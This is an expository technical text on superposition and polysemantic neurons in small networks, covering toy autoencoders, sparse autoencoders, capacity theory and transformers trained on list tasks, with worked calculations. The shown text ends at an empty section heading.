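# Superposition and polysemantic neurons in small game-playing and specialist networks

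## What it means for several features to share a neuron

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. In many layers, each number is the activation of a neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Researchers who inspect activations often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share neurons. Much of the evidence comes from language and image models, which train on very varied data. A network that only plays chess has far less variety to represent, so one might expect its neurons to be easier to interpret.

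A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input. These are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional activation space, and the number of dimensions is called the layer's width. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so the more strongly the property is present, the further the point moves in that direction. When several features are present, their contributions add together.

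Suppose a chess network has a layer of two neurons that must represent three facts: a white knight stands on f3, a black queen stands on d4, and an en passant capture (a special pawn capture that is legal for only one move) is available. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but the layer can still represent all three facts if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, a geometry that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each feature's reading is the projection of the activation onto its direction. When only the knight fact is true, the knight reading is 1 and each of the others is −½. These unwanted readings are called interference. A ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them, so all three readings are correct. Readings become inaccurate when features that share dimensions are active together.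 If the knight and queen facts are both true, each reads at half strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for a position with none of them, so no method of reading can tell the two positions apart.

The amount of interference therefore depends on how often features are active together. A feature is sparse if it is active on few inputs. En passant is available in few positions, so that feature is sparse, while a knight on f3 is common. Two independent features that are each active in 1% of positions are both active in one position in 10,000. Sparsity makes interference rare, but it does not remove the overlap between directions. For *d* unit-length directions in *m* dimensions, with *d* larger than *m*, the squared overlaps over ordered pairs sum to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*, which is 1.5 for the three chess facts. In *Toy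 Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small autoencoders in which packing appeared only once features were sparse enough.

Some game-playing networks are transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in its input sequence, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention modules move information between positions, and blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it at each position. The nonlinear function inside an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons meaningful units. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron"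 for coordinates that the architecture singles out. One can ask whether an individual MLP neuron is interpretable, but in the residual stream it only makes sense to ask this about directions.

### Sharing, packing and computing

The claim that a neuron responds to several things is often confused with two other claims. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Under the stricter standard in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a neuron is polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the network's behaviour on both.

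Superposition is a claim about a whole layer, so it needs evidence beyond polysemantic neurons. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt has two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated error. When the recoverable features outnumber the layer's dimensions, some neurons must represent more than one feature. Each feature can still be confined to one neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, for 200 features in total.

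Polysemantic neurons are not proof of packing, because they can arise in at least three other ways. The simplest is rotation. Suppose the knight feature is on neuron 1 and the queen feature is on neuron 2, and both directions are then turned by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and turning them back recovers everything. Training can also leave neurons mixed. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least as many neurons as features, in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron and training left them there.

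The third way comes from the training objective. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive situations, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. The neuron that fires for two situations gives better predictions, although nothing is in superposition. The argument uses cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for predicting the next word, and also applies to networks trained with the same loss to predict the next move of a game.

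The remaining claim is that a network computes with packed features as well as storing them. In the chess example, a knight on f3 attacks a queen on d4, and a network might need to derive "the knight attacks the queen" from two facts that it holds in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that something like this can happen by training networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Giving each input its own two neurons, one for each sign, would cover only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse, the trained networks shared neurons between inputs and handled more features than they had neurons. Computing still takes more width than storing. For one family of yes-or-no tasks that Shi and colleagues review, the width needed to store *d* outputs grows only with log *d*, while a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any task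 in the family needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(*d* log *d*).

### How researchers look for features

The direct approach is to see which inputs activate a single neuron. Board games make this easier because code can label every position with board-state properties such as "knight on f3". Suppose 100 positions out of 1,000 have that knight, and a neuron fires on 80 positions, of which 60 have it. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are on knight positions, 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of knight positions on which the neuron fires, 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.67, and it is high only when both are high. For graded quantities, such as how far White is ahead, researchers use R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the quantity. A value of 1 means perfect prediction,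 and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

Such scores depend on what level of activation counts as "firing". Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script whose precision was 25% when it was barely active and 98% at high activations. Looking only at the inputs that excite a neuron most therefore makes it seem more selective than it is, and many neurons that appear to respond to one feature at high activations respond to several at lower ones.

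A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from all the neurons in a layer together. The researcher records activations for many inputs, labels each input with the property, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. Accurate predictions on new inputs show that the property is linearly readable from the layer. They don't show that the network uses it, since many functions of the input are readable even in networks with random weights. Testing whether the network uses the property requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes a neuron's or feature's contribution and measures how the output changes. If the probe predicts poorly, the property may still be present in a form that a linear rule can't read well. For example, when two equally rare, independent features are represented as opposite directions along one dimension, the best linear readout of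 either has an R-squared of ½, while the R-squared of a readout with a ReLU approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A probe is also limited to properties the researcher has chosen to label.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to fill that last gap. An SAE is a second, simpler network that trains on the recorded activations of the first:

1. An encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero.
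2. A decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds up the results.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the original vector, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps few entries active at once.

The directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns form a dictionary, and researchers inspect the inputs that activate each entry. An SAE can reveal properties that nobody had thought to look for, but it is poor evidence of how many features there are, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Barez and colleagues add that an SAE can recover interpretable features from a layer with no superposition, and that two SAEs with different random starts often agree on fewer than half of their features.

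Feature splitting also makes features hard to count, because a larger dictionary tends to divide one feature into several finer ones. Bricken and colleagues observed this with base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 entries had one feature for base64 text, one of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. Some of the splits were informative, since one of the three features picked out base64 strings that encoded ordinary text. But the underlying network was the same each time, so a longer list of features doesn't prove that more features share the layer's neurons. An entropy-based count of "effective features" gives less weight to entries that carry little activity, but it also depends on what an SAE has learned.

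A transcoder uses a sparse dictionary, as an SAE does, but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each entry therefore links a condition to an effect, for instance "knight on f3 and queen on d4" to "attack on the queen". This makes a transcoder better suited than an SAE to studying computation. However, it is still a substitute for the layer, and may produce nearly the same outputs through a different computation. Feature splitting and the choice of dictionary size are also problems for transcoders.

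### A small network trained on broad data

The natural comparison for small specialist networks is the 2023 language model in which Bricken and colleagues found the base64 and Arabic features. It was a single-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text that includes web pages, scientific papers and code. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion of the model's activation vectors and studied one dictionary of 4,096 entries most closely. Of those entries, 168 never fired on 100 million test examples and another 292 fired less than once in a million, which leaves 3,636, or about seven per neuron.

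One of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the scorer could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. A control suggests that the features were not just patterns in the text. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, they got mostly features for single words and fragments, and could make little sense of the rest.

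For the reasons above, 3,636 is not a complete count, but the result is still good evidence that a small network can represent more features than it has neurons when its training data are broad. Researchers have since used the same method to extract millions of features from large language models, so the 2023 model is now useful mainly as a baseline. It had few neurons, almost all of them uninterpretable, and its training data covered nearly every subject.

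### What narrow data could change

The expectation under test is that a network trained on one task should have more readable neurons, because its data contain fewer concepts and it therefore has fewer features to pack together. Even if there is less packing, the neurons may not be more readable, because rotation, chance and the training loss can all make a neuron respond to several features in a layer that has enough neurons for every feature. The amount of packing also depends on three quantities, and narrow data need not change them all in the same direction.

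A chess network may have more features to represent than it has neurons, even though it needs none for Korean or base64. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 simple facts about which piece is where, or 736 without pawns on the first and last ranks, where they cannot stand. That already exceeds the 512 neurons of the 2023 model, before counting attacks, pins or threats. A network need not represent all of these separately, but training only on chess may also reward finer distinctions than a general language model would keep.

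How often each feature is active could matter as much. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in the 2023 training data, so it could share neurons with very little interference. In chess data, features such as a castled king are active much of the time, so they would often be active together and sharing a neuron would cause more interference. Other chess features are sparse, since a board has at most 32 pieces and so no more than about 4% of those 736 facts can be true at once.

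Designers choose a layer's width, and they tend to build small networks for narrow tasks. Whether features must share neurons depends on how many features there are relative to the width. A designer who expects half as many features but makes the layer a quarter as wide doubles the number of features per dimension.

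## When packing features pays in a toy autoencoder

A researcher using a toy autoencoder knows from the start what the features are, and can change their number, their sparsity and the width of the layer one at a time. Much of the theory of superposition builds on the toy autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022.

An autoencoder compresses its input into a smaller hidden layer and then tries to rebuild the input from it. Here the input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix *W* to get a hidden vector with only *m* dimensions:

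*h* = *Wx*

It then uses the same matrix, transposed, to rebuild the input:

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *i* of *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction that represents feature *i*. If the network does not store a feature, the length of its column is close to zero. The bias *b* has two uses. For a feature that the network has dropped, a positive bias can make the output equal the feature's average value. For a stored feature, a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance *I*ᵢ:

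loss = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. It stored the *m* most important features at right angles and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. In that version, an active feature causes errors on every feature whose direction overlaps with its own, and these errors always add more to the loss than storing extra features removes. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative errors, so storing extra features can reduce the loss overall. This helps more as features become rarer, since fewer inputs then contain several at once.

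### From two directions to a pentagon

The simplest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues has five features of decreasing importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero in 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped only the least important. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

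The pentagon produces positive interference between features, which the opposite pairs avoid. Each direction is 144 degrees from two of the others, and the ReLU removes the resulting negative readings. But it is only 72 degrees from its two neighbours, so an active feature produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of them. A negative bias cancels some of this interference but also reduces the real signal, so the network learns longer weight vectors to compensate.

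Larger networks behaved in much the same way. As features became rarer, networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, or 80 in 20, packed the less important features first and the most important ones only later.

To find where packing begins, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and a single hidden dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the share of inputs on which each feature was active from 100% down to 1%. At each setting they trained ten networks and discarded the worst. Depending on the setting, the networks stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions along the hidden dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so the researchers describe the onset of superposition as a phase change.

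### Two features in one dimension

A short calculation shows where such a boundary comes from. Suppose two equally important features are each active independently with probability *p* and take a random value between 0 and 1 when active.

If the features share the dimension as opposites, *W* = [1, −1] and the bias is zero. The hidden value is *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). When at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. When the values are 0.7 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability *p*², so the expected loss is *p*²/3.

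If the network stores only the first feature, *W* = [1, 0] and the first output is always correct. The network minimizes its loss on the second feature by using the bias to output that feature's average value, *p*/2. The expected loss is then the variance of the second feature, *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

Sharing has the lower loss when

*p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4,

which is when *p* is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At *p* = 0.05, sharing costs about 0.0008 and storing one feature costs about 0.016, roughly 19 times as much. At *p* = 0.6 the order has reversed, with losses of 0.12 and 0.11. The two losses are equal at the threshold but the weights are quite different, so a small change in *p* makes the better solution jump from one arrangement to the other.

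The threshold is lower if the second feature matters less. If its importance is *r* and the first feature's is 1, sharing causes equal errors on both features and gives a loss of (1 + *r*)*p*²/6, while dropping the second gives a loss of *r*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). Sharing is then better when *p* is below 4*r*/(2 + 5*r*), which is 0.16 at *r* = 0.1 and about 0.02 at *r* = 0.01. Sharing introduces errors in the more important feature to represent one that hardly matters, so it is worthwhile only if the two are rarely active together.

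Whether packing helps also depends on the values the features take. Many facts about a board game are either true or false. Shi and colleagues work through this on/off case, in which sharing gives a loss of 2*p*² and dropping a feature gives a loss of *p* if the network outputs zero for it, so the threshold is ½. They point out that outputting the average is better, which reduces the loss from dropping the feature to *p* − *p*² and lowers the threshold to ⅓. On/off features are harder to pack because two that are active together cancel completely, whereas two graded features usually leave part of the larger one readable.

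These calculations compare two fixed solutions, but training can find others. It can change the biases and the lengths of the weights, and it can also put both features in the same direction, so that each output is the average of the two. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the 2022 work, which found this "confused feature" solution in the version without a bias. It appears when both features are important and often active. When they are equally important, its loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, exactly the loss from storing one feature and outputting the other's average. So 4/7 is a good guide to when storing features as opposites stops being worthwhile, but it does not describe everything a trained network might do.

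### Fractions of a dimension

With many features, the arrangements become more varied. Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 hidden dimensions and changed how rare the features were. As the features became rarer, the number of dimensions per stored feature fell unevenly. It stayed close to 1 for one range of settings and close to ½ for another, because opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range.

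To look at features individually, the researchers defined a dimensionality for each:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores feature *i*. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including feature *i*, extends along *Ŵ*ᵢ. A feature with a dimension to itself has a *D*ᵢ of 1, a feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions has ½, and a dropped feature has 0. The trained networks' values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular arrangement of features.

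| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they occupy | Dimensions per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another spread out over a sphere. The two problems are similar because, when features are equally important and very rare, nearly all the loss comes from inputs with one active feature, and reducing that loss amounts to keeping the feature directions apart.

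Elhage and colleagues suspected that shapes this neat were partly a quirk of their model. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) has since explained why the shapes appear in that model. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues trained 3,200 of these autoencoders, each with 1,024 equally important features, at widths from 16 to 512 and over a wide range of sparsity. The *D*ᵢ values in a network can add up to at most *m*, and in these networks the total came very close to *m*.

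They then proved that if the total is exactly *m*, the features divide into groups, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others, so features in different groups do not interfere. Within a group, the directions cover the subspace evenly, an arrangement called a tight frame. If a group has five features of equal length in two dimensions, each must have a *D*ᵢ of ⅖. All the shapes in the table fit this description.

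The proof assumes that the layer is full, and the evidence that training fills it comes only from experiments on this kind of network. The fit was slightly worse for very rare features, some of which were spread over several groups.

### How the loss divides up the space

The geometry does not explain why one feature gets a whole dimension while another gets half or none. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a problem of allocating a limited resource. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it occupies, the same quantity as *D*ᵢ. Total capacity cannot exceed the width of the layer, so giving one feature more eventually leaves less for others.

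At the lowest possible loss, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if, even when it has nearly all of one, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this shared amount. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that some set of weights can produce each allocation.

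Whether features share dimensions depends on how the benefit of representing a feature changes as it gets more capacity. If returns diminish, giving two features half a dimension each can be better than giving one feature a whole dimension. If returns increase, the best solution concentrates capacity on as few features as possible and drops the rest.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Each hidden neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output adds up the neurons. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

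(*κ* − 1) Σᵢ (‖*W*ᵢ‖² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)².

The first term is the error in each feature's own contribution, and the second is the interference between features. *κ* is the kurtosis, a feature's average fourth power divided by the square of its average square. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for sparse features, which are usually near their average and occasionally far from it. A high kurtosis gives missing features more weight in the loss relative to interference.

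In this model, sharing dimensions can be optimal only if *κ* is above 3. The best solution then gives a full dimension to each feature whose importance is above a threshold *λ*, drops those below 2*λ*/(*κ* − 1), and makes those in between share dimensions. The threshold *λ* depends on how many dimensions are available. As features become sparser, *κ* rises and a wider range of importance leads to sharing.

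For example, suppose a network with two neurons has to represent four features with importances of 3, 1, 1 and 0.1. Their kurtosis is 11, as it would be if each feature equaled plus or minus a fixed value on one input in eleven and zero otherwise. The best allocation gives the first feature a whole dimension, the next two half a dimension each, and the last one nothing. Sharing a dimension between the two middle features adds about 3.3 to the loss, whereas storing one and dropping the other would add 10. If the features are active on half of all inputs, the kurtosis is 2, and dropping one of the middle features adds less to the loss (1) than the best way of sharing (1.33).

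Requiring a kurtosis above 3 gives activity thresholds that can be compared with those for the autoencoder. A feature that is zero when inactive and spread evenly between −1 and 1 when active meets this requirement if it is active in fewer than 60% of inputs, close to the 57% in the two-feature calculation. For an on/off feature, with kurtosis measured around its average, the limit is about 21%. The two models have different tasks and nonlinear functions, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that both have a limit.

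The shapes are less robust than the thresholds. Scherlis and colleagues found that the features sharing dimensions in their network form one large group, rather than the separate pairs and pentagons of the autoencoder, and they attribute the difference to the architecture. The polygons are therefore not worth looking for in a chess network, though the division into dedicated, shared and dropped features might be.

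### How much packing can gain

The examples so far show when packing lowers the loss, but not by how much when there are many features. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on how far the best possible weights reduce the loss compared with always outputting zero. Their autoencoder has no bias, treats all features as equally important, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as *t*³. Feature values can be positive or negative.

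If the directions do not overlap, the reduction is proportional to *pm*, since the network can store at most *m* features and each is active with probability *p*. If they overlap and the features are very rare, it is proportional to *pm*^*q*, where *q* is the power. For a cubic function and 10 dimensions, the factor multiplying *p* rises from 10 to 1,000, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify. The result covers features active in at most about one input in 1,000. When *q* is 1, the network is linear and the two expressions are equal, so packing brings no gain of this kind. This agrees with the linear networks of 2022.

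For more common features, under a further assumption about the feature values that a bell curve satisfies, the reduction in loss is at most proportional to *m*, however the features overlap. Packing can therefore improve on separate directions by a factor of at most about 1/*p*. The possible improvement is large if features are active once in 1,000 inputs and small if they are active on every second input. The proof does not depend on the power function, so the limit is more relevant to other networks than the exact gain for rare features.

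These bounds describe the best possible weights. The proof shows that the large gain is possible by constructing a set of directions algebraically, using finite fields. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that ordinary training would find such structured directions. When they optimised networks numerically, with 6,000 features in 10 or 15 dimensions, the results followed the predicted pattern for very rare features but were ambiguous otherwise.

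### Mixed neurons in a layer with enough room

Like a residual stream, the hidden layer of the 2022 autoencoder has no neurons in the strict sense. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some networks had neurons of both kinds. But the added ReLU does nothing useful for this task, and trained networks tend to work around it. Networks that need the ReLU to calculate something are a better test.

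In that experiment, neurons became polysemantic because there were too few of them. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) explained how chance can make neurons polysemantic even when there are enough. Because the starting weights are random, each feature initially affects one neuron more strongly than the others. Training strengthens that connection, and a penalty on activations weakens the rest, until one neuron represents the feature. If two features start with the same strongest neuron, both may stay there. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity, and found that either the penalty or noise in the neurons can cause it.

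With *d* features and *m* neurons, there are *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in *m* chance of starting on the same neuron. In about half of these collisions, the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, so the output ReLU can separate their outputs and training does not move them to different neurons. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about *d*²/(4*m*). For 256 features, that is about 64 with 256 neurons and still about 4 with 4,096. The number of shared neurons in trained networks followed this formula closely, so having a few more neurons than features is not enough to make every neuron monosemantic.

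The training inputs in these experiments contained only one feature at a time, so two features on one neuron never interfered. If features are often active together, sharing a neuron causes errors that training can reduce by separating them. Incidental polysemanticity is therefore most plausible for pairs of features that rarely or never occur together.

Another kind of overlap disappears with further training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) replicated the 2022 experiments and included a control with 20 features and 20 dimensions. The network had room to represent every feature perfectly, so none should have overlapped. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition when each was zero in 95% of inputs, and 82% when each was zero in 99%. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero. Rare features appear in few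 training examples, so the network takes longer to separate them.

Bal's measurements for networks with more features than dimensions are less reliable. The formula leaves out the scaling of *W*ᵢ to length 1, so a feature the network has dropped can score as if it had a dimension to itself. According to these measurements, all 80 features have their own dimension in one 20-dimensional network, which is impossible. The fully trained control avoids this problem because a loss near zero means the network has dropped no features.

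The control matters for specialist networks because their rarest features may also be undertrained. Elhage and colleagues found that features can jump from one fraction of a dimension to another during training, with a drop in the loss each time. Overlapping directions at a single checkpoint may therefore be temporary. Comparing several checkpoints, or training for longer, would help show whether the network has too few dimensions or has not finished learning.

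### What this implies for narrow data

Elhage and colleagues found that the amount of packing in the autoencoder hardly depended on the number of features, as long as they greatly outnumbered the dimensions. Going from 400 features to 200 in a 30-dimensional layer should therefore change little. Narrow data would make a clear difference if it left a network with about as many useful features as dimensions. A 512-dimensional layer that represents the 736 piece-on-square facts is not far from this point. If 224 pairs of facts each shared one dimension, the other 288 facts could each have their own, but no dimensions would be left for other features.

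Narrow data can also make some features too common to pack together. An on/off feature that is true in half of all positions exceeds the ⅓ threshold for packing it with an independent, equally common feature. Most piece-on-square facts are well below this threshold.

The two-feature calculation also extends to features that differ in how common they are. If graded features of equal importance are active with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, sharing gives a loss of *p*₁*p*₂/3 and dropping the second gives a loss of *p*₂/3 − *p*₂²/4. Sharing is better when *p*₁ is below 1 − ¾*p*₂. If the second feature is active in 1% of inputs, sharing is better even if the first is active in 99%. Making the second feature rarer reduces the benefit of storing it, but it reduces the interference by about the same proportion. If the rare feature has only a tenth of the importance, sharing is better only when the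 common one is active in less than about 18% of inputs. Many rare but useful features can therefore make packing worthwhile, even in a domain with few common ones.

A feature can be too rare to be packed. Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features arranged as a pentagon and changed how often one was active. When they made it more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and eventually the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. In a pentagon, an active feature causes an error on its neighbours even when they are inactive. As a feature becomes rarer, the benefit of storing it shrinks, but the error caused by its neighbours does not.

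Independence is the least realistic assumption for a board game. A square holds only one piece, so "white knight on f3" and "white bishop on f3" are never true together. The *p*² in the two-feature calculation is therefore replaced by the probability that both are active, which is zero. The two features can share a dimension as opposites without adding error, however common they are. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never occurred together, the networks tended to place them in opposite directions.

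Features that tend to occur together are harder to pack. The networks represented them with perpendicular directions when there was room, and otherwise with directions close together. When there was very little room, a network could merge two of them into one direction and lose the difference between them. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

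Narrow training data can make it harder for features to share dimensions. Suppose chess makes up 0.1% of a broad dataset and White has castled in half of the chess positions. A network trained on the whole dataset can store "White has castled" in the same dimension as a recipe feature, since the two almost never appear together. A network trained only on chess has no recipe features, so "White has castled" must have its own dimension or share one with another chess feature, which is much more likely to be active in the same position. The toy model therefore predicts that a chess network would give common, important features their own dimensions and pack the rare and mutually exclusive ones together.

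## Small networks trained on exact calculations

Unlike a toy autoencoder, a network trained to reverse a list or add two numbers has to learn its own features, but the task is simple enough that researchers can work out roughly which features it requires. The training data are far narrower than a chess network's, so if narrow data removes the need for superposition, the effect should be clearest in these networks. The features are hard to count, however, because a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary tends to split them and raise the count.

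### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by how evenly a layer's activity is spread over an SAE's dictionary. They run the SAE on a large sample of inputs and add up how strongly each entry fires. Entry *i*'s share of the total is *p*ᵢ (a share of activity here, not the probability of being active). The number of effective features, *F*, comes from the entropy of these shares:

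*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

*F* = exp(*H*(*p*))

If ten entries have equal shares, *F* is 10. If one entry accounts for nearly all the activity, *F* is close to 1. Dividing by the number of neurons, *N*, gives the measure of superposition:

*ψ* = *F*/*N*

Suppose an SAE on a layer of three neurons has four entries, whose activations over the sample total 800, 400, 200 and 200. Their shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The entropy is ½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ¼ ln 8, or about 1.21, so *F* is about 3.36 and *ψ* is about 1.12.

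| Shares of activity | *F* | *ψ* with three neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 3.36 | 1.12 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.18 | 0.39 |

Bereska and colleagues describe *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and count a layer as in superposition when *ψ* is above 1. This differs from the usual definition because *F* gives little weight to rare features. For example, one feature might always be active while 100 others are each active on 1% of inputs, all equally strong when active. The common feature then accounts for half of the total activity and each rare one for 0.5%, so *F* is only 20. A layer of 30 neurons that stored all 101 features would have a *ψ* of 0.67, even though 101 independent features cannot have perpendicular directions in 30 dimensions. The measure can therefore miss the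 packing of rare features, the features that toy autoencoders pack most readily.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, over nearly the full range of sparsity. They calculated reference values from each autoencoder's weights, then estimated superposition again using only an SAE trained on its activations. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. A high correlation means the measure can rank networks reliably, but the correlation would be the same if every estimate were twice the true value.

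The estimate also depends on how the SAE is trained. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a penalty on activations of 0.1 or more, *F* levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising, which they attribute to feature splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. They recommend comparing only networks measured with the same SAE settings.

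### Reversing and sorting lists

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to transformers that reverse or sort short lists. The lists had at most five positions and five possible symbols, so there were only 3,125 full-length lists. Some transformers came from Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and others that turns a short program into transformer weights. Others had matching architectures but learned the task through training.

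The compiled transformer for reversal had a residual stream with 45 dimensions. To see how far the stream could shrink, the researchers trained a matrix *W* to compress it to *N* dimensions and expand it again with ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx*). This is the toy autoencoder's formula without the bias, so the ReLU could remove interference if packing was worthwhile. *N* counts dimensions of the residual stream, not neurons.

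Both the compiled and the trained transformers settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. As the reversal transformer shrank from 45 dimensions towards 12, *ψ* rose from about 0.3 to 1. Below 12 dimensions, *F* fell along with the number of dimensions, and accuracy dropped and eventually collapsed. If the transformer had been able to pack its features, it would have kept all 12 and *ψ* would have risen above 1. Sorting followed the same pattern.

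Bereska and colleagues think the network probably did not pack features together because they are active too often to share dimensions. Every list requires much the same computation, so features that shared a dimension would interfere on a large fraction of inputs. This agrees with the toy autoencoder, which gives common features their own dimensions. The researchers did not separately test the explanation by making the features rarer and checking whether packing appeared. One way to make them rarer would be to use a larger vocabulary. With 100 symbols, a feature for a single symbol would be active at about 1% of positions.

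Frequency alone may not explain the result. If the transformer had a feature for each of the five symbols, each would be active at about a fifth of positions, which is below the ⅓ threshold for packing two independent on/off features. Each position also holds only one symbol, so two of these features would never be active together and could share a dimension in opposite directions without error. Either the transformers rely on other features that are active more often, or something else prevents sharing. The experiment does show that a small network on a very narrow task can have about as many effective features as it needs dimensions, with no sign that it can pack them further.

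### Parity and modular arithmetic

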